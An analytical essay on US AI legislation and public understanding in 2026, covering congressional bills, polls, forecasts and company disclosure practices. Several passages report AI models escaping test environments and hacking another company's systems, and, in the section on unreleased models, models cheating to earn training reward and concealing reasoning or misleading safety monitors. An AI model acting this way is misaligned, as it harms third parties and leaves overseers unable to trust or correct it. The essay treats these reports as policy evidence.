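On 29 September, Trump, several cabinet members and House Speaker Mike Johnson had lunch at the White House with AI executives. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that day. It says each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". When a reporter asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

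The summer's incidents and growing public unease explain why the White House wanted to be seen doing something, but they could equally have led to a law. Industry lobbying and personal relations better explain why it chose voluntary promises. Johnson described the text as a statement of principles "on behalf of the industry", and Trump's answer was about the executives' character. There is no account of anyone showing officials a model at the lunch or citing a fact about one.

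On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a stricter alternative, a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and to report urgent safety incidents within 72 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked the request by objecting. He said the bill gave the department too much power, that federal standards should also deal with state laws, and that the United States was in a race with China.

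After a private session about AI with the head of the National Security Agency, Warner proposed compulsory government access. Johnson, who had a private session with Altman, promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not promise a bill.

The content of the sessions may explain some of the difference, since a security agency and a company's chief executive would stress different things. Party is probably a better explanation. Warner was in the minority and free to press the White House, whereas Johnson led the House and was allied with a president who opposed new rules. But party wasn't decisive either, because some Republicans broke with the president's position. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, argued for compulsory testing in an article the same day.

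### What the November elections changed

In November, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

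The exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so people angry about noise and higher electricity bills would count alongside people who fear superintelligence. The result gives legislators a reason to act on AI but little indication of what to do. A survey from earlier in the year, cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), suggests that most of the public already wanted more regulation before Mythos. It found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little. The election may have affected policy more by changing who would be in charge than by changing voters' views.

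The effect of the elections is clearest in how the bills treat state laws. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state rules on developing AI models for three years. Their July bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations in areas such as audits and incident reports. A mid-September draft by Senate negotiators would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep any state law stricter than the federal one. By early December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

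Unlike a briefing on what Mythos can do, a large Democratic victory gives people a reason to change their minds about state law. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their leadership on 18 November, had said that he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than federal standards. Trahan could now hope to pass a bill without Obernolte's party in control, and Obernolte hasn't signed on to the new version.

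Legislators wanted the power to block dangerous models even before the elections. The July FRONTIER Act gave the commerce secretary emergency authority to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. The Senate draft in September also included a power to block unsafe models. The elections may have made it easier to ask for more of this power.

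### Where the December bills came from

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer cites recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Maloy, the only Republican of the three, says that companies should have to show they have done the necessary work, and that someone outside the company should check it.

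None of them mentions a briefing or a demonstration. Beyer's chorus of experts could include people he heard in private, but many experts had spoken publicly by then. Jacobs's remark closely matches what happened at Hugging Face. A press release isn't proof of why legislators acted, since they may choose reasons that appeal to voters and leave out what persuaded them in private. Even so, the attack is a much better supported cause of the SAFE AI Act than any briefing.

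Industry lobbying was better documented than the briefings. In October Anthropic confirmed that it had been circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under the bill, the government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon killing or badly hurting over 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. These terms would make a repeat of June's events very difficult.

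The December bills differ from Anthropic's draft on the points where it would have limited the government most, which suggests that Anthropic did not get its way. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary block a release, and the three bills leave stronger state laws in place, while Anthropic's draft would have overridden some of them. All of the bills use outside evaluation, as Anthropic's draft does, but so did the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, months before Anthropic's became public.

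Common Dreams reports that Amodei published further proposals on 30 November, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The post came 11 days after the SAFE AI outline and two days before the draft text, so it is very unlikely to have shaped either. But the sponsors had asked for advice while they were drafting, and Anthropic or its rivals may have given some. A record of who suggested which provision would be the best evidence of lobbying, and Beyer's office could publish one.

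### What the government would know under each bill

Hashim and colleagues report that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much officials would find out for themselves.

| Bill | Who would examine the models | What officials would have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Their own test results, before internal use as well as before release |
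| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Those organisations' findings, before deciding whether to approve a release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Audit findings, and companies' reports on incidents and on AI that helps build AI |

The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most direct knowledge. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain ability, or how much computing power and other inputs go into them, and require meaningful human oversight of the work. In practice, this could stop a company from fully automating its research. Limiting the growth of ability requires continual measurement, so CAISI would need its evaluators inside the companies all the time. The act would make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm others, which would give companies a reason to look for problems before an evaluator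 finds them.

Under the MONITOR Act, officials would get their information second-hand, but they would have strong leverage to demand more because companies would need approval to release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. For example, Altman told OpenAI's staff in the summer that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer.

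The FRONTIER Act relies most on paperwork. Its July version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations, and put heavier duties on developers that spend more on AI. Officials can check a count of operations without understanding what the model does, so the threshold is a practical first filter, but it would miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power. According to Policy Gradients, only the largest developers would have had a licensed verification organisation judge whether their safety practices were adequate. Those in the tier below would have needed only a certificate that they were following their chosen framework.

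The Hugging Face attack is a hard test for the bills because it happened before OpenAI would have needed approval to release the model. Officials would have learned about the attack from incident reports only after it happened. A government evaluator working at OpenAI might have noticed that the test was badly isolated, but only if the company had let evaluators watch its internal tests as well as run their own.

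The SAFE AI Act would have made more difference in June. When Jassy called on a Thursday, Bessent had a report from one company about another and apparently nobody to check it. If evaluators had already been inside Anthropic, he could have asked them to try the jailbreak on Mythos, Fable and an older model already on sale, and gotten at least a rough answer before the Commerce Department acted on Friday night.

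## What the public learns and how debate responds

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, officials could question the company's engineers about the jailbreak. Everyone else had to work out what had happened from press reports. The public usually learns about an unreleased model from a company announcement, a leak, an official's remark or a published test. People can try the model themselves only if the company releases it.

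### What gets lost on the way

A company knows its own model best, but it also chooses what to claim when announcing it. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat model releases and their documentation as advertising for customers and investors, and uses Claude Mythos Preview as an example. Even accurate advertising can blur an important distinction. Anthropic claimed that Mythos was a leap both in finding software flaws and in working out how to exploit them. Epoch AI weighed the public evidence for each claim separately and found much stronger support for the claim about exploiting flaws.

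When officials describe what a model did, they tend to leave out the conditions. Andrew Garbarino told reporters that Mythos had robbed a bank, but not what kind of bank or how many attempts it took. Leaks can reveal things a company would rather not announce, but a source who wants to stay anonymous often can't hand over the documents that would prove the story.

Published test reports keep more of the detail, but readers can still confuse versions of a model. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had an early version and a much stronger one, which Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. Sceptics said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on hacking tests, but this was true only of the early version.

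Once a company releases a model, anyone can try it on tasks that no presenter chose. But they get it with the safeguards on, and by then the company may have a better model that it hasn't released.

### Wanting rules and knowing what AI can do

Polls show that most Americans want AI regulated, but few test what people know about AI. One that does is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in September and October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.

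Respondents took a 16-item quiz on what AI can already do. About 24% got at least 12 items right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got fewer than 8. Many knew that AI can recommend films and translate accurately. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down.

Among high scorers, 79% said possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. High scorers were also more enthusiastic about some of the benefits. For example, 91% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers.

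This doesn't establish that learning about AI makes people worry, because the quiz may have produced part of the pattern. People who already fear AI are more likely to say that it can deceive humans and resist shutdown, and the quiz marked both answers correct. Suppose two people each get 10 of the other 14 items right. The one who thinks AI can do both things scores 12 and falls in the high group, while the one who thinks it can do neither scores 10 and falls in the middle group. Bryson Gillette could check this by rescoring the quiz without those two items. High scorers were also older and better educated than low scorers, which could affect their views.

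People who said they knew a lot about AI had quite different opinions from people who scored well on a test of that knowledge. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of people with low test scores. A poll that asks people how much they know could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from one that tests them.

People at every level of knowledge wanted regulation. Nearly three-quarters of all adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and it was the first or second choice of all three groups. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

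The wording may have raised respondents' concern. Before answering questions about superhuman AI, they read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Few respondents came to expect such a fast transition, so they weren't simply repeating what they had read.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows more clearly how much the form of a question matters. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and asked in several different ways about holding back AI development.

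| What voters had to decide | Share who favoured holding back |
|---|---|
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% |
| Whether they agree that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% |

A campaigner for a ban could accurately quote the 82%, and an opponent the 21%. The proposals differ, since AI could be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But people also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when offered no alternative.

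The institute's wording may also have favoured regulation. Its option for mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while its option for no regulation left users responsible for anything illegal. Even so, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across all eight versions of the question. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, which is close to what President Trump had ordered eight days before the poll began.

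The stated margin of error, 4.2 percentage points, is about what a random sample of 540 people would give. It doesn't allow for the possibility that people who sign up for online survey panels think differently from those who don't.

A poll by a different organisation offers some evidence that the majority wasn't a product of campaigners' leading questions. For the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), YouGov surveyed 1,601 Californian adults on behalf of the California programme of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Respondents generally wanted the government to make companies test their most advanced systems and publish plans for preventing harm. About 70% also thought AI was important to the national economy, so people can want safety rules without disliking the technology.

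Survey results can be very different when people answer in their own words. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers in mid-2024 to name their biggest worry. Only 3% named existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. When choosing from a list of harms, researchers and the British public had the same top three, which were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

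O'Donovan and colleagues criticise surveys that ask for the probability of extinction, because a single number doesn't show how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Asking for a single worry also leaves out information, since a researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction might still worry more about misuse that is already happening. The results also cover only 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

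The exit poll of November 2026 was even further from measuring what people know about frontier AI. Its 56% figure combines the 23% of voters who told NBC that data centres were crucial to their vote with the 33% who called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes the subject as "AI data centers", and Lau and colleagues describe it as AI and data centres. Someone who read only Lau and colleagues' description could easily conclude that most voters were worried about AI itself.

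NBC and CBS probably don't provide independent evidence either, because one company, SSRS, ran exit polls for a consortium of media organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026). Voters could also call several issues crucial or major, and nearly nine in ten described the cost of living that way.

Opposition to data centres seems to be mostly about their local effects. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed building data centres in their communities. When they explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

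### Forecasts by the public and by experts

Experts' forecasts of AI progress on software tasks have so far been closer than the public's, though they may also have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of experts, the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

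Some of the questions used METR's "time horizon", which rates AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured in the time a skilled human needs. When the survey began, the best model's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, meaning it succeeded four times out of five on tasks of that length.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 (median) | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
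| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours (median) | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

On 8 May, METR put the 80% horizon of Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record for the year can only rise, so the public's median forecast was already too low with more than seven months left in the year. The other two medians could still have been right, but a further 13% increase would have taken the record past both.

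The groups disagree much more about when models will reach eight hours. The Mythos result is just under 1.4 doublings short of that. If the horizon doubles every seven months, which the AI Policy Institute gives as the approximate pace since 2019, a model would reach eight hours around the end of February 2027. That is earlier than the median superforecaster expected and about a decade earlier than the public did. Progress could slow, but it would have to almost stop for the public's medians to be right. Those medians imply that the horizon doubles to three hours in about eight months and then takes another decade to reach eight.

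Complacency doesn't seem to be why the public expects slow progress, since the public was also the group least likely to think AI would benefit the country.

Forecasts of AGI will take longer to check. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. American national security practitioners gave a much earlier date, 2032, but the definition behind the later dates is demanding, since it requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

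### Too dangerous to release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The episode became a standard example of an AI company raising a false alarm.

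GPT-2 is a good reason to be sceptical of a company's predictions, but one false alarm is weak evidence that the next will also be false. There was also much less evidence in 2019, when OpenAI was guessing what people might do with fluent text. By the time people debated Mythos, government scientists had tested it and companies had used it to find real flaws in their software.

In May 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argued that people were reading too much into METR's graph of time horizons. The graph put Mythos at 16 hours, but that is the length of task it completes only half the time. Marcus thinks reliability is the main problem with this kind of AI, and the much shorter length of task that Mythos completes 80% of the time supports his point. He adds that METR tests only software tasks, and that much of the recent progress probably came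 from tools used alongside the model, such as code interpreters.

He also warns against assuming that growth will continue. A baby may double its weight in four months, but nobody expects it to keep doing so. He points out that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure of ability.

On hacking, however, Mythos was well ahead of the trend. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In February the AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace, though the institute says it is unclear whether this is a new trend.

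Marcus's argument therefore counts against the idea that Mythos was close to superintelligence, but not against Anthropic's decision to withhold it. Anthropic withheld the model because of its hacking ability, and a hacker who can keep trying doesn't need the model to succeed every time.

Sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered companies up to $100 million in credits to search their code, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

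The public evidence doesn't settle how dangerous a general release would have been, partly because the AI Security Institute had tested Mythos only on undefended networks.

Withholding a model also makes it harder to test what sceptics say about it. Marcus predicted that Mythos would complete less than 20% of the tasks on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much online work an AI can do. Testing that prediction would require access to Mythos.

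### Models that stay inside the company

The dispute over Mythos at least concerned a model that some outsiders had used. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 24 November, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had made public, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some were outside the two companies, so it is unclear how many were employees.

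The sources described two problems. Developers train models partly by trial and error, rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers have also relied on models to write out their reasoning so that a monitor can spot dangerous plans, but this fails if a model conceals its reasoning or misleads the monitor, as some of these models reportedly did. People inside the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

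Outsiders can verify some of what unreleased models can do. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem mathematicians had been unable to solve for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model. If the proof is correct, they will know that the model can help with mathematics of that difficulty, but not how much of the work the mathematician did or how many attempts failed.

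They can't check the claims about control in the same way. Outsiders don't know the model's name, the instructions it received or the number of tests, so they can't reproduce what the employees saw. Readers also can't tell whether the sources were describing separate incidents. If all of them had read the same internal report, two dozen accounts would be only one piece of evidence. Testing the model after its release wouldn't settle the matter, because the company would probably have retrained it and added safeguards.

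OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the sources' account or confirmed a particular incident.

Employees who own shares might gain from making their company's models sound powerful. But the story didn't obviously help Anthropic, whose shares fell below their initial offering price in premarket trading that day, according to a Yahoo Finance report relayed by IBTimes UK. The fall could have had other causes. Senator Brian Schatz responded publicly to the story, saying it would be "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act. He couldn't verify the story from the article alone, though he may also have had private information.

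If companies stop releasing their best models, the public will no longer be able to learn about them by using them. Withholding them wouldn't remove the danger, as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were unreleased.

### Secrecy and partial disclosure

Secrecy can prevent harm. Publishing an unpatched flaw, a reliable jailbreak or a working recipe for a virus could help an attacker, and it cannot be undone.

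But secrecy prevents the public from judging whether a danger is real and whether officials have responded sensibly. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models because of a jailbreak they couldn't examine. A company can also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing safety failure. Even limited disclosure lets outsiders challenge a claim. Anthropic had published some of the flaws that Mythos found, so the start-up AISLE could report that small, openly available models recognised several of them too.

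The strongest argument for secrecy applies to instructions for causing harm, which the public rarely needs to hold a company to account. The UK AI Security Institute published how often Mythos succeeded, how much computing it used and what the test left out, without giving readers an attack they could copy. Companies could do the same for their demonstrations.

A company could keep the details of a software flaw private until the flaw was fixed, and still prove later that it had known about them. It would write a description of the flaw, add some random text so that nobody could guess the contents, and run the document through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. It would publish only the string at first. After the software's maintainers had fixed the flaw, the company would publish the document, and anyone could run it through the same function to check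 that the strings matched. A match would prove that the company had written the description by the date it published the string, but an auditor would still need to see the logs to check that the model had found the flaw without human help.

Incident reports could work similarly. A company could promptly say which model was involved, what harm it did and whether the problem was under control, then explain the method once others had protected themselves. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants such reporting made compulsory. They also describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members, which plans to investigate incidents through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. These investigations could inform Congress quickly, but the public would learn little unless the caucus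 published its findings.

Companies could also regularly publish how their most capable internal model performs on the tests they use for released models. This would show the public roughly how far the internal model is ahead of the released ones, without revealing how the company built it. An outside evaluator should choose some of the tests, because a company could otherwise report only those that made the gap look small.

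Checking claims like those in the Axios article requires someone who can see the evidence and protect the source. If employees could legally take transcripts to a regulator, its staff could question the company, repeat the test and publish a short finding without naming the employee or releasing the transcripts. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, about 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported protections for whistleblowers at AI companies.
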